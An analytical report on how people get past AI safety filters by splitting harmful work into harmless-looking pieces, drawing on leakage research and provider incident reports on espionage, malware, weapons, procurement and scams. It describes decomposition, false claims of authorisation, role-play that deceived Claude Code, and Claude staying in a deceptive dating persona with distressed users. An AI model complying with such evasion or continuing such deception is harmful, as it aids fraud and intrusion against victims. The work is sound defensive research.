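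This is why the paper treats filtering as a problem of computer security. The usual machine-learning approach is to make the classifier more accurate, but that doesn't help against someone who only requests permitted pieces. Security engineers often manage problems they can't fully solve by limiting who has access to what and monitoring users, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend adapting such methods.

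Another of the paper's results, about filters that judge meaning, uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether any given program behaves acceptably. The authors acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the practical problem is hard too. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a related limit for prompt filters that have much less computing power than the model they protect. A provider could escape that limit by using a stronger filter, but that filter still couldn't take into account pieces it never receives.

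The argument about pieces does not by itself show a practical risk. Any text consists of letters, and a useful model has to be able to write letters, so in principle a user can assemble any forbidden text from permitted output. But a user who knows which letters to put in which order already has the text, so the letters provide no uplift. Glukhov and colleagues recognise this limitation and say that the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

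The risk depends on how much of the difficulty lies in making the pieces and how much in knowing how they fit together. The fraud ring already knows that a fake company needs a website and some staff, so it needs only the pieces. A beginner in a laboratory may not know how the pieces fit together. The beginner could ask the model, but a request for the whole plan is easier to recognise than a request for one part.

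An AI may refuse some parts of a divided request. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally defines a divided request as one in which no single part is harmful, but it also allows for AI agents that refuse some of the parts. When Brown and colleagues divided harmful biology questions, GPT-5 still failed to give the correct answer about half the time, though refusal is only one possible reason.

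In principle, a provider could check combinations as well as pieces if it allowed only a fixed list of requests and answers. But even 1,000 permitted answers would form over 166 million sets of three, and the product would work like a large lookup table, which few people would pay for. A more promising approach is to judge several sources of information together. The 2023 paper didn't study such methods. It predicts that they would remain vulnerable to division into pieces but doesn't prove it, so its result is strongest against filters that judge one text at a time.

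### Measuring what permitted answers reveal

Sorting answers into permitted and forbidden is crude when each answer helps a little toward a harmful goal. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much a person learns about a forbidden answer from permitted ones.

Take a forbidden question q with a correct answer a. The asker begins with some confidence that a is correct, written p(a | q). After a series of permitted exchanges h, the asker's confidence is p(a | h, q). The leakage is:

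**leakage = p(a | h, q) × log [p(a | h, q) ÷ p(a | q)]**

The formula takes the logarithm of the final confidence divided by the initial confidence, then multiplies it by the final confidence. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 10% to 90% the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, because both are ninefold, although an asker at 0.9% still has almost no idea of the answer. With natural logarithms, multiplying by the final confidence gives 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

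The researchers tested the measure by having a small model question a larger model behind safety filters. They used 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, all of which the filters would block if asked directly. On average, the small model learned more from permitted answers than from a standard method of tricking the larger model into answering.

However, dividing the questions often failed. Many of the computer-security questions made no sense without details from the original, and some of the chemistry questions asked for a single fact and couldn't be divided. Experts hadn't judged the questions explicitly dangerous in themselves, so the experiment is evidence that information leaks, but only indirect evidence that the leaks would help anyone do harm.

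The measure depends heavily on what the asker already knows. A person who goes from 1% confidence to certainty has a leakage of 4.6. For someone who starts at 50% it is 0.69, and for an expert who was already certain it is zero, even if all three read the same answers. A provider can't observe the starting confidence, so the paper defines safety by the worst case over a set of possible askers, which somebody has to choose.

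Leakage also measures only knowledge, so it misses saved labour. A measure of uplift based on new abilities has the same flaw. The translated message has a leakage of zero because it teaches the fraud ring nothing about fraud, even though it saves the ring work.

### How the answers add up

Suppose a filter keeps the expected leakage of any single exchange below a limit ε, whichever asker in the set is using it and whatever they ask. The 2025 paper proves a bound for k exchanges in separate conversations:

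**expected leakage over k exchanges ≤ k × ε + a term for dependence between the exchanges**

If the exchanges are independent conditional on the forbidden answer, the last term is zero and the total leak is at most the sum of the individual leaks. A hundred exchanges with a limit of 0.01 each can then leak at most 1 in total. They may leak much less, since many answers repeat what the asker has already learned.

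The dependence term can also account for all of the leakage. Suppose a safe has a four-digit code. One person holds a random four-digit number, and another holds the number that gives the code when added to it, ignoring any fifth digit. Each number alone leaves all 10,000 codes equally likely, so each leaks nothing and k × ε is zero. Anyone with both numbers can open the safe, so the combined leakage is 9.2. A reviewer who saw only one number would be right to call it uninformative, but couldn't calculate the dependence term without knowing the other.

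The simple sum is therefore reasonable when each permitted answer is a separate clue to one fact, but less reliable when the answers are useful mainly in combination, as the message, the profile and the website are.

### The price in usefulness

A strict limit on leakage restricts honest users as well. The paper assumes that they too want information, and bounds how much they can learn from one answer:

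**honest user's gain ≤ ε + H + R**

H is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the forbidden question would still be about the honest user's question. R is the information the model's answer gives about permitted conclusions on the forbidden question, for example that a suspected method doesn't work. The bound holds for every forbidden question and every asker in the set, so the smallest value of H + R gives the tightest bound.

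When the honest question is unrelated to anything forbidden, H is large and the bound hardly matters. But a vaccine researcher may need almost the same knowledge as someone who wants to make a weapon. H is then close to zero, and the researcher can learn little more than ε unless R is large.

The paper illustrates such a guarantee with a filter that gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe but useless, such as an empty reply. If the most revealing answer would leak 2 units and the provider wants a limit of 0.5, then t is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%. Honest users also get a real answer only a quarter of the time, because the filter can't distinguish them from dishonest ones. A dishonest user who asks four times gets one real answer on average.

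The bound is an upper limit on how safe and useful a product can be at the same time, and a real product may be well below it. A provider with a poor classifier can become both safer and more useful by improving it. The theorem only rules out achieving perfect safety and perfect usefulness together when honest and dishonest users need the same knowledge. It does not directly cover translation or web design, where the honest user wants work done and may learn nothing from it.

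### What per-request review can still do

Refusals do make criminals work harder. *Dark AI* (2026), by the security company BI.ZONE, analyzed more than 7,400 AI-related posts on underground sites and found that over 77% were about getting around the restrictions on public models. Criminals probably wouldn't discuss refusals so much if refusals never got in their way, although some of the posts presumably help others avoid them. In prompt logs that Cisco Talos recovered from attackers' machines, one user had to keep persuading a model to continue.

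Many offenders also make their aims fairly obvious. An honest person wouldn't send the same text, so the indistinguishability argument doesn't apply to them. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that training safety classifiers to identify what the user is trying to do improves their judgments, which would be impossible if requests carried no evidence of intent. But, as Wybitul points out, users supply this evidence themselves and can easily invent it. Offenders also have a reason to remove any cue that works well.

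Nobody knows how many offenders already hide their purpose. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", and a scammer who requested only harmless-looking translations would probably not appear in such a report.

A whole conversation usually gives a reviewer more evidence than a single request. Cues from separate requests are more likely to be independent than cues from one short message, so they can raise the probability of misuse faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judging an account is easier than judging a query, because an account may have made hundreds of queries and an attack that has already happened can serve as evidence of intent. The indistinguishability argument still applies to conversations, since an honest marketing agency could in theory have the same conversation as the fraud ring, but this becomes less likely as the record gets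 longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements and argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. They disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse content that is harmful in itself. Rescorla takes a similar middle position, calling safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and recommending attention to what happens downstream.

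Filters therefore have some use, but when honest and dishonest users send nearly the same request, no reviewer who reads only that request can reliably serve one and refuse the other. Even a model that finds every cue in the text won't have facts about the sender that the text leaves out. The provider has to risk either helping a dishonest user or refusing an honest one, and the choice should depend on how bad the harm would be and how much the answer would add to it. For example, the provider should translate a polite investment message if there is a 2% chance that it came from a scammer and free translation software is available to everyone.

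## Cyber intrusion and weapons cases

AI companies have published several investigations of people who used AI to get harmful work done in ordinary-looking pieces, for purposes ranging from password theft to building a guided rocket. The companies could usually read the requests but had to infer what users made with the answers. The cases are therefore better evidence of how offenders ask for help than of how much damage the help did.

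### Building blocks for malware

In 2025, OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking malware developer who had used ChatGPT. It refused when the developer asked directly for some malicious programs. The developer had more success asking for small pieces of code that each did one job, such as uploading files through a chat app. Other requests were mundane, such as scripts for filling in job applications.

OpenAI describes the outputs as "not inherently malicious" unless someone misuses them elsewhere. That is easier to accept for the code that uploads files, as backup programs also do, than for some of the other code, which helped to hide programs from antivirus software or read passwords saved in a browser. Security testers request such code, but few other people do, so a reviewer would have had more reason to suspect one of those requests than a request to translate a polite message.

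OpenAI believes the pieces were for remote-control and password-stealing tools. The developer used several accounts. The link to crime came from outside ChatGPT, where the people behind the accounts posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. OpenAI closed the accounts, shared identifying details with other companies and concluded that its models had provided no new capability.

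The same OpenAI report describes a group of Korean-language accounts that each handled a different part of the work. One might work on browser extensions and another on setting up a private network. Most software firms divide work this way too. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow periods. They also drafted what looked like phishing emails, and their activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had investigated. But OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in those attacks, and nobody could show that the suspicious components OpenAI had seen were used in them.

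The evidence was firmer for a group of Chinese-language accounts used to write phishing messages and work on malware. Someone registered one of the ChatGPT accounts with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. This connects a user to an attack, but it still doesn't connect a particular ChatGPT answer to one. OpenAI judged that the people using the accounts mainly wanted to do their existing work faster.

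### An espionage campaign run by agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them.

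The attackers built software that broke each intrusion into tasks and passed them to separate copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One copy might look for weaknesses in a network while another checked whether a password worked. Companies pay security testers to do both, and according to Anthropic each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The copies had no access to the wider purpose.

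The attackers also told Claude, falsely, that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. The separate tasks were ones a real tester would have set, so the lie and the division of work reinforced each other. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude's cooperation, so we can't tell from this case whether dividing the work would have been enough without it.

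This operation differed from the malware developer's in where the pieces were put together. The attackers' software used the results of each task to set the next, and Claude did most of the tasks, so Anthropic's records contained much of the operation as well as its components. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it went on for so long. Anthropic counted thousands of requests at the attack's peak, often several per second, which no human tester could have sent by hand. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations.

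Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. The company estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

The percentage measures Claude's share of the work, not uplift. The attackers had considerable resources and relied mostly on freely available security tools. The percentage also excludes much of the work that made the operation possible, such as building the software that ran it. Anthropic and outside experts told CyberScoop that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Claude's results were also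 unreliable, sometimes including passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery, so the attackers had to check them.

### Refused whole, answered in parts

In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, the same user tried both approaches. GTG-30006, an Iranian actor, used free Claude accounts across 16 one-person organisations. The actor wanted spyware and a phishing site aimed at people inside Iran, disguised as tools for getting around censorship and as a Farsi news brand. The pages were meant to deliver malicious content only to visitors in Iran, so a researcher who opened one from abroad would probably have found nothing wrong.

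Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests. The actor also split projects into web-development jobs that Anthropic describes as individually benign, and spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently" against these tactics.

This is the closest the published incidents come to a controlled comparison, because the user and the aim stayed the same while the form of the requests changed. But Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, which could have been anywhere below nine in ten. If the nine-in-ten figure for openly malicious requests comes from exactly ten requests, it is also imprecise, since nine refusals out of ten are compatible with a long-run rate as low as about 56%. One in ten of the openly malicious requests was not refused, even without being divided.

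Some of the pieces were less innocent than "web development" suggests, including a fake login page for an antivirus product that sent visitors' passwords to the actor. Such a page is close to harmful in itself. Each request may have looked more harmless than the finished page because it covered only a part, or Claude may have failed to recognise something it should have refused. These explanations call for different remedies, because a better classifier could catch a fake login page but not a part that an honest page would also contain.

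Anthropic banned the accounts. It concluded that the actor had used Claude to build and test tools rather than to run live operations, and it reports no victims. It doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the actor.

### A rocket and a purchasing department

Weapons work also involves a lot of ordinary engineering. GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. It used Claude Code in place of human programmers to write software that steers and steadies a flying vehicle. Civilian drones need such software too, and much of the programming and testing is similar.

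The members ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, as on a small engineering team. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The members concealed what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed their full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The company found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development.

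The assembly took place in a workshop and on a test range, where a provider would ordinarily know nothing of it. But the group came back to Claude within hours of test-firing a rocket to work out what had gone wrong. From this, the provider could tell that the group had combined the components with hardware. Anthropic infers that the test failed, and it has no evidence that the group ever put a working weapon into use.

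In all four of the weapons-development cases in the report, Anthropic found that the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. This mattered a great deal, because few people who could persuade Claude to write the same code would have had a rocket to use it in. The group had also built a set of simulation tools that runs offline without Claude. Banning the accounts stopped further help, but the group kept the work it already had.

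In the procurement case, GTG-27006, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find suppliers, draft requests for price quotes and write tender documents. The goods had both civilian and military uses and included oxygen equipment for aircrews. Claude also collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender and merged spreadsheets. None of this work involved weapons engineering. Anthropic says such activity is hard to identify because the requests "seem individually mundane".

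Together, the documents set up a purchasing network that sent European goods to Russia through companies in mainland China and Hong Kong. The emails to suppliers hid the final recipient. For some orders, the user cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers, but for others Anthropic could not confirm the customer.

The manager also had Claude write briefings for a director that explicitly described the arrangements as a way around European trade controls. Any one of these briefings would have been enough evidence for a reviewer. But a system that judged each request separately could have refused the briefings and still drafted the price requests, because only the shared account linked them. Anthropic banned the account for breaking its usage policy and its rules on supported regions, since the manager had used a VPN to hide a location where Claude isn't available.

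A person's other work can make the pattern harder to see. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing attack drones, and eight of those accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

People divided work to hide its purpose long before AI. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive research because they hadn't been told the overall goal. A copy of Claude that receives one task from an attacker's software is in a similar position.

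### Logs from the offenders' machines

The cases so far come from providers, whose records cover only their own services. Cisco Talos instead used records kept on offenders' own computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, describes what a team of six learned from prompt logs left by Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so the study isn't limited to one provider's users. Hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

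Most of the time the offenders only had to claim they had permission, and the model went ahead. One operator was sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, and the model called the project "phishing-adjacent". The model dropped its objection when the operator claimed, without proof, that the recipients were past users of the same website, although the names of the project's address lists suggested that they were other companies' customers.

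That failure had little to do with composition, because the model had the evidence against the operator but accepted a weak excuse. A more sceptical model could have done better with the same information, but even a perfectly sceptical one would have failed on the Russian procurement manager's price requests.

In one clear example of divided work from the logs, a toolkit named Hephaestus ran break-ins without human supervision, using more than a dozen agents with separate roles. No agent had the whole objective or a task that resembled a complete attack. The operators also preferred neutral wording. Talos found that they had broken into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign that any model objected.

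The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* presents this method as the main finding, but it is one of several methods in the study.

Models maintained some refusals. One declined to run an attack program against a company's live website without written authorisation, and it identified a fake staff form as an attempt to collect passwords. The same user got help elsewhere by claiming to own the site. In a different operation, a model's refusal to look for flaws in an app delayed the user but didn't prevent the harm, because the user switched to an uncensored model that did the work.

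People's results depended heavily on their existing skills. Beginners got programs that technically worked but that they couldn't improve or repair. One fairly inexperienced tester had an AI build and run a password-guessing tool, and the surviving log records about 1.9 million attempts and no successful login. The bulk-mail operator was a poor programmer but knew the email business well, and Talos judged that AI had greatly extended what this person could do. The operator supplied nearly everything except the programming, which came from the AI. The system still had persistent faults, many of which the AI had introduced in earlier changes.

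A complete log didn't always show whether someone was an offender. Some users were searching for security flaws in the hope of earning the rewards that many companies offer. One had a file listing the systems the client had authorised for testing, and Talos concluded that this was probably a legitimate researcher. Another had documents that suggested real consulting work but also attacked a server that the user admitted didn't belong to the client. A model that receives only one request from a log can hardly be expected to know who is an offender when investigators with the whole history remain unsure.

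The sample leans towards careless people because it includes only those who left their logs exposed. Careless offenders may well be the ones who don't bother to divide their work.

### What 832 banned accounts asked for

The largest of these studies, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examines many accounts briefly instead of a few in depth. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers classified what each account did using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

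| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---:|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a computer's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare, and far fewer used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. If the pattern holds more widely, a provider will usually see tools being built but seldom see them used, so it will still mostly have to infer assembly. The pattern may be changing, though, since techniques that imply the user is already inside a network became somewhat more common in the second half of the year.

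Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. They didn't multiply these because one missing element would then reduce the total to zero. A user with working malware and no known victim still gets a substantial score, which suits a provider that rarely learns about victims. The score ranks cases by how much they should worry a defender and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

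GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet a list of its techniques looks unremarkable. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, and several accounts in the low-risk group used more than 30. It stood out because its software chained the techniques together and let Claude choose the next move. This is the composition problem at the level of a whole account. An analyst who checked the techniques one at a time would have rated one of the most serious cases as middling.

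The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see a real shift towards live attacks but acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the increase. The study included only accounts with enough detail, so the selection of accounts could also explain part of the increase.

The study appears to conflict with Talos on skill. Talos found that skill largely determined results, whereas among the banned accounts technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28, or about 8% of the variation). This is partly because the two studies measured different outcomes. Talos looked at whether the finished product worked, while the risk score gives weight to the model's contribution, which can be large because the user is unskilled. Highly skilled offenders who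 avoided detection would also be missing from the accounts, which could weaken the correlation.

### What the reports can establish

The incident reports are strong evidence that the composition problem occurs outside laboratories, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens. Two competing providers and a security company, working from different records, all found people using ordinary-looking pieces of work to cause harm.

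Published cases and a provider's own records can both misrepresent how many offenders divide their work into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose 1,000 offenders use a chatbot and 200 of them divide their work. The provider catches a tenth of those 200 and half of the other 800, whose requests are easier to recognise. Of the 420 people caught, 20, or about 5%, divided their work. The provider then publishes the ten most interesting cases, five of which involve division. A reader of the published cases would estimate the share of offenders who divide their work at 50%, and an analyst with the provider's full records would estimate it at 5%, but the true share is 20%.

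The known cases are probably distorted in two opposite directions. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases for being notable and new, which favours elaborate operations. But it also observes that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, and that more capable users make each exchange look plausible. Providers are therefore least likely to find the people who are best at dividing their work.

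The reports also do not show how common misuse is. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Without knowing how many networks it missed or how many honest users made similar requests, readers cannot calculate a rate of misuse or how often a warning sign would correctly identify it. For example, the accounts of many ordinary firms work in narrow time windows and keep to separate tasks, as the Korean-language accounts did.

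Each provider also sees only the use of its own models. In the cases OpenAI had found by October 2025, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), attackers typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the plan. OpenAI repeated in February 2026 that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. One of the weapons researchers Anthropic banned used Claude to build targeting software and connected it to a private model on an internal network. When access is stolen or resold, the provider may also attribute an offender's requests to an innocent customer.

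Publishing cases can help companies connect their evidence. OpenAI discovered that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic was run by an actor OpenAI had disrupted the previous year, and it credited Anthropic's detailed report for the connection. Until then, each company had investigated part of the actor's activity.

The assembly is the least certain part of most cases. The evidence for it differs in strength:

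- GTG-1002 did much of its assembly through Claude, and Anthropic confirmed some of the break-ins.
- The Yemeni group described a test, which is good evidence that it had combined the parts, though the evidence comes from the group itself.
- The Russian procurement manager described shipments and customers, some of which Anthropic couldn't confirm.
- For the Russian-speaking malware developer, OpenAI had posts on Telegram and the pieces of code, and called the assembly only likely.

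Investigators who start from a victim can fill part of this gap, because they find the finished attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines records from Google's model Gemini with investigations by Mandiant, the company's incident-response business. A team with both sources can sometimes compare what people asked a model with what investigators found on a victim's computers. This is still difficult because malicious code rarely shows which model, if any, wrote it.

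Providers are also reporting on their own products, and they decide which cases to make public. A dramatic case shows that the company is vigilant and its model is powerful, but it also exposes a failure of the safeguards, so providers have reasons both to publish such cases and to withhold them. Anthropic published details that reflect badly on it, including the weaker results against GTG-30006's divided work.

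### One route among several

People can get harmful help from AI by dividing the work into separate requests, but the evidence doesn't show that this is the main way they get it. All five of the main provider cases here involved dividing the work, but they weren't chosen at random, so they don't show how common the method is. Most also involved some other deception. GTG-1002 invented an employer, the Yemeni group hid the product, and the Russian procurement manager concealed the buyer.

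In the Talos logs, which cover more ordinary offenders, claiming to have permission was often enough. This fits the effort involved, since a false claim takes one sentence, while dividing a project well requires a plan and enough knowledge to put the results together. An offender has little reason to divide a project until the easier approach fails. The malware developer got building blocks from a model that refused direct requests, and GTG-30006 had most of its direct requests refused.

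If so, better refusals should lead more people to split up harmful tasks, at least among those with the skill to do it. Others will switch to a model without safeguards, as the user in the Talos logs did, if one is good enough for the job. Nobody has yet published figures that would test this, such as the share of divided requests before and after a provider tightened its rules.

People may also often split up projects for reasons other than deception. Programmers have always broken large projects into small tasks, and people who run several AI agents usually give each one a role. The Yemeni group assigned roles partly to hide its aims, according to Anthropic, but a legitimate aerospace firm might organise its agents the same way. One fraudster in the Talos logs planned around the limit on how much text a model can handle at once, and honest users often start new sessions because of that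 limit. As more people hand whole projects to agents, providers will receive more fragments from everyone, and division alone will be weaker evidence of deception.

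## Fraud cases

Fraud is the clearest form of the composition problem because its components are mostly ordinary business writing. A fraud ring needs advertisements, staff biographies, translations and polite replies to customers, just as every company does, whereas some of the malware developer's code looked suspicious on its own.

The sentence "withdrawals take two working days" can be true on an honest trading website and false on a fake one. An analyst can find out what a suspicious program does by running it, but a reviewer would have to check this sentence by investigating the company or waiting to see what happens to the deposits.

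### Contact, pressure and payment

OpenAI describes scams in three stages. The "ping" is a cold contact, the "zing" makes the target excited or afraid, and the "sting" extracts money or valuable information. OpenAI's October 2025 report covers scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They mostly used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as translation, and mainly added AI to scams they already knew how to run.

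The later stages of a scam usually give a reviewer more evidence. An opening message may be only a greeting, but members of the Cambodian network that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 later promised "risk-free" investments, told targets to keep conversations secret and asked for deposits to unlock supposed rewards. An honest firm has little reason to write such messages. By the time they appear, though, the provider may already have translated weeks of friendly conversation.

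Very short messages reveal the least about their purpose. The accounts in OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) translated short comments between Urdu and English for a scam that offered people highly paid work, then required them to deposit their own money before they could collect their earnings.

Some of the work had no connection with victims. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Any employer that houses its staff might ask for the same help. Some operators also asked about the criminal penalties for online scams, as a journalist or a worried relative might.

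A request can contain an entire deception and still be ambiguous. In one Cambodian operation, targets joined a WhatsApp group where about half a dozen seemingly independent people were discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written every part and used ChatGPT to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. Receiving every part from one user is a useful clue, but someone translating a film script or a real group chat would send the same kind of text.

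Other users revealed their intent through their requests. A network very likely based in Nigeria asked how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with advertisements, how to mask its location and how to avoid social media platforms' restrictions. It also had the model check its proposed advertisements against a platform's published terms, which careful advertisers also do.

### Three checks for every scam

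People use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, which OpenAI estimates is up to three times as often as others use it for scams. If OpenAI counts both uses in the same way, the estimate implies at least several hundred thousand uses for scams a month.

The ratio is probably too favourable. People checking a suspicious message generally say so, but a scammer asking for a translation doesn't mention the scam, so OpenAI is likely to miss more of the harmful use. If it recognised only half of that use, a measured ratio of three would mean a true ratio of one and a half. The ratio also doesn't compare benefit with harm, because one check may protect one person while a scammer can send one translated message to thousands.

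The estimate does show that a model can help both the scammer and the target with the same message. In every scam operation in the October 2025 account, OpenAI saw ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for people who asked about it. When one of the company's investigators pasted in a screenshot of a text message from fake TikTok recruiters, ChatGPT correctly warned about it. The recipient of such a message can tell the model that it came unexpectedly from a stranger, which a scammer asking for a translation leaves out.

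### A dating agency and six law firms

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two more operations that very likely originated in Cambodia. The first, which OpenAI called "Date Bait", targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency and aimed them at social media users interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators and automated software continued the conversation on the messaging app Telegram, and a "mentor" then pressed the target to pay for a series of tasks.

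The messages to targets resembled those of a real but disreputable dating service. The internal paperwork was far more revealing. Scammers asked ChatGPT for daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. One user who wanted tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation. A fraud ring does not need to deceive its own staff, so these reports, like the Russian procurement manager's briefings, are useful evidence if the provider can link them to the other requests.

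The other operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the money, and they impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They told targets they would charge nothing until they had recovered all the money, then asked for fees in advance. They most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from targets, sometimes in the style of a lawyer. They also generated fake bar association membership cards, which, like forged passports, are harmful in themselves.

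Some influence operations also use fake organisations with invented staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes several that used fake journalists and a think tank to spread political messages. A provider that recognised an invented biography would still not know which kind of deception it was for.

OpenAI's evidence about losses came mainly from what the scammers typed. In the Date Bait case, their messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. The FBI had issued a public alert about the fake law firms, which is evidence, independent of the chat records, that the scheme reached real people.

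AI-written text probably didn't decide how well these operations did. OpenAI judged that targeted advertising was a key driver of engagement in Date Bait, and that a scam's method of distribution generally plays a significant role in its success. The scammers bought the advertising elsewhere to complement the AI-written text, and without it the receptionist would have had few people to talk to. OpenAI also warns that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

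The 2026 network in Cambodia, which probably operated in or around Poipet, ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Some operators used a dating persona to build trust before proposing an investment in cryptocurrency or gold. A reviewer looking for investment fraud could therefore read most of such a conversation without seeing investment mentioned.

OpenAI also found records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, as well as conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts. It couldn't determine any individual's circumstances, but the person asking for a translation may have been a victim of trafficking. This makes it harder to judge a request by the sender's intentions, because the sender may not have chosen the work.

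### Dating apps with 4,700 AI personas

In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a China-based app studio that it calls GTG-15001. The studio used Claude to build a network of more than 20 dating apps and to pose as many of their users. It advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

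Users in the United States swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were Claude personas and the rest were real people the studio had recruited. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users bought more with in-app coins. The studio was selling the conversation itself, so it had a reason to keep it going. In most romance fraud, the conversation instead prepares the victim for a large payment later.

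The recruited workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude couldn't do, and this helped convince users that the apps were genuine. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow. For some messages, a small model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The same model rated the attractiveness of faces and moderated photos and voice recordings, while an image-editing model produced profile pictures. Suggested replies, edited portraits and fictional characters all have many honest uses.

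The studio's system prompt (the standing instructions an app's operator gives the model) read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. According to Anthropic, the deception and the way the studio made money "were not visible from inside any exchange".

The system prompt told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. These instructions don't prove fraud, because a companion app might also want its characters to stay in character even when customers know they are talking to software. But in a small number of the sampled exchanges, including some in which users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude had enough information to identify the harm in its reasoning and still continued in character.

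For the rest, a reviewer would have needed facts from several places:

| What made the conversations deceptive | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|
| The studio advertised the people on its apps as real | The apps' public marketing |
| Users paid to continue conversations | The apps' prices and payment records |
| About three in four profiles were AI personas | The studio's own systems |
| The apps invented likes and visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot | The studio's own systems |
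| More than 20 differently named apps belonged to one network | Code and accounts compared across apps |

The studio's public marketing would probably have been the most useful evidence. It promised customers real people, while the studio's system prompt told a program to hide that it was automated. Either document might seem harmless on its own, but together they reveal the deception, so no one would need to read a private conversation.

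It was difficult to compare the studio's descriptions of its apps with its instructions to Claude. The studio got access to Claude through resellers and rotated its accounts, so Anthropic couldn't simply look up the customer's app. Apple and Google, which run the app stores, could see the descriptions but not the instructions. The studio also designed the apps to behave differently during store review and varied their code so that the stores wouldn't link them to each other.

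Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies. It gives no figure for what users spent, so their losses are much harder to estimate than the extent of the deception.

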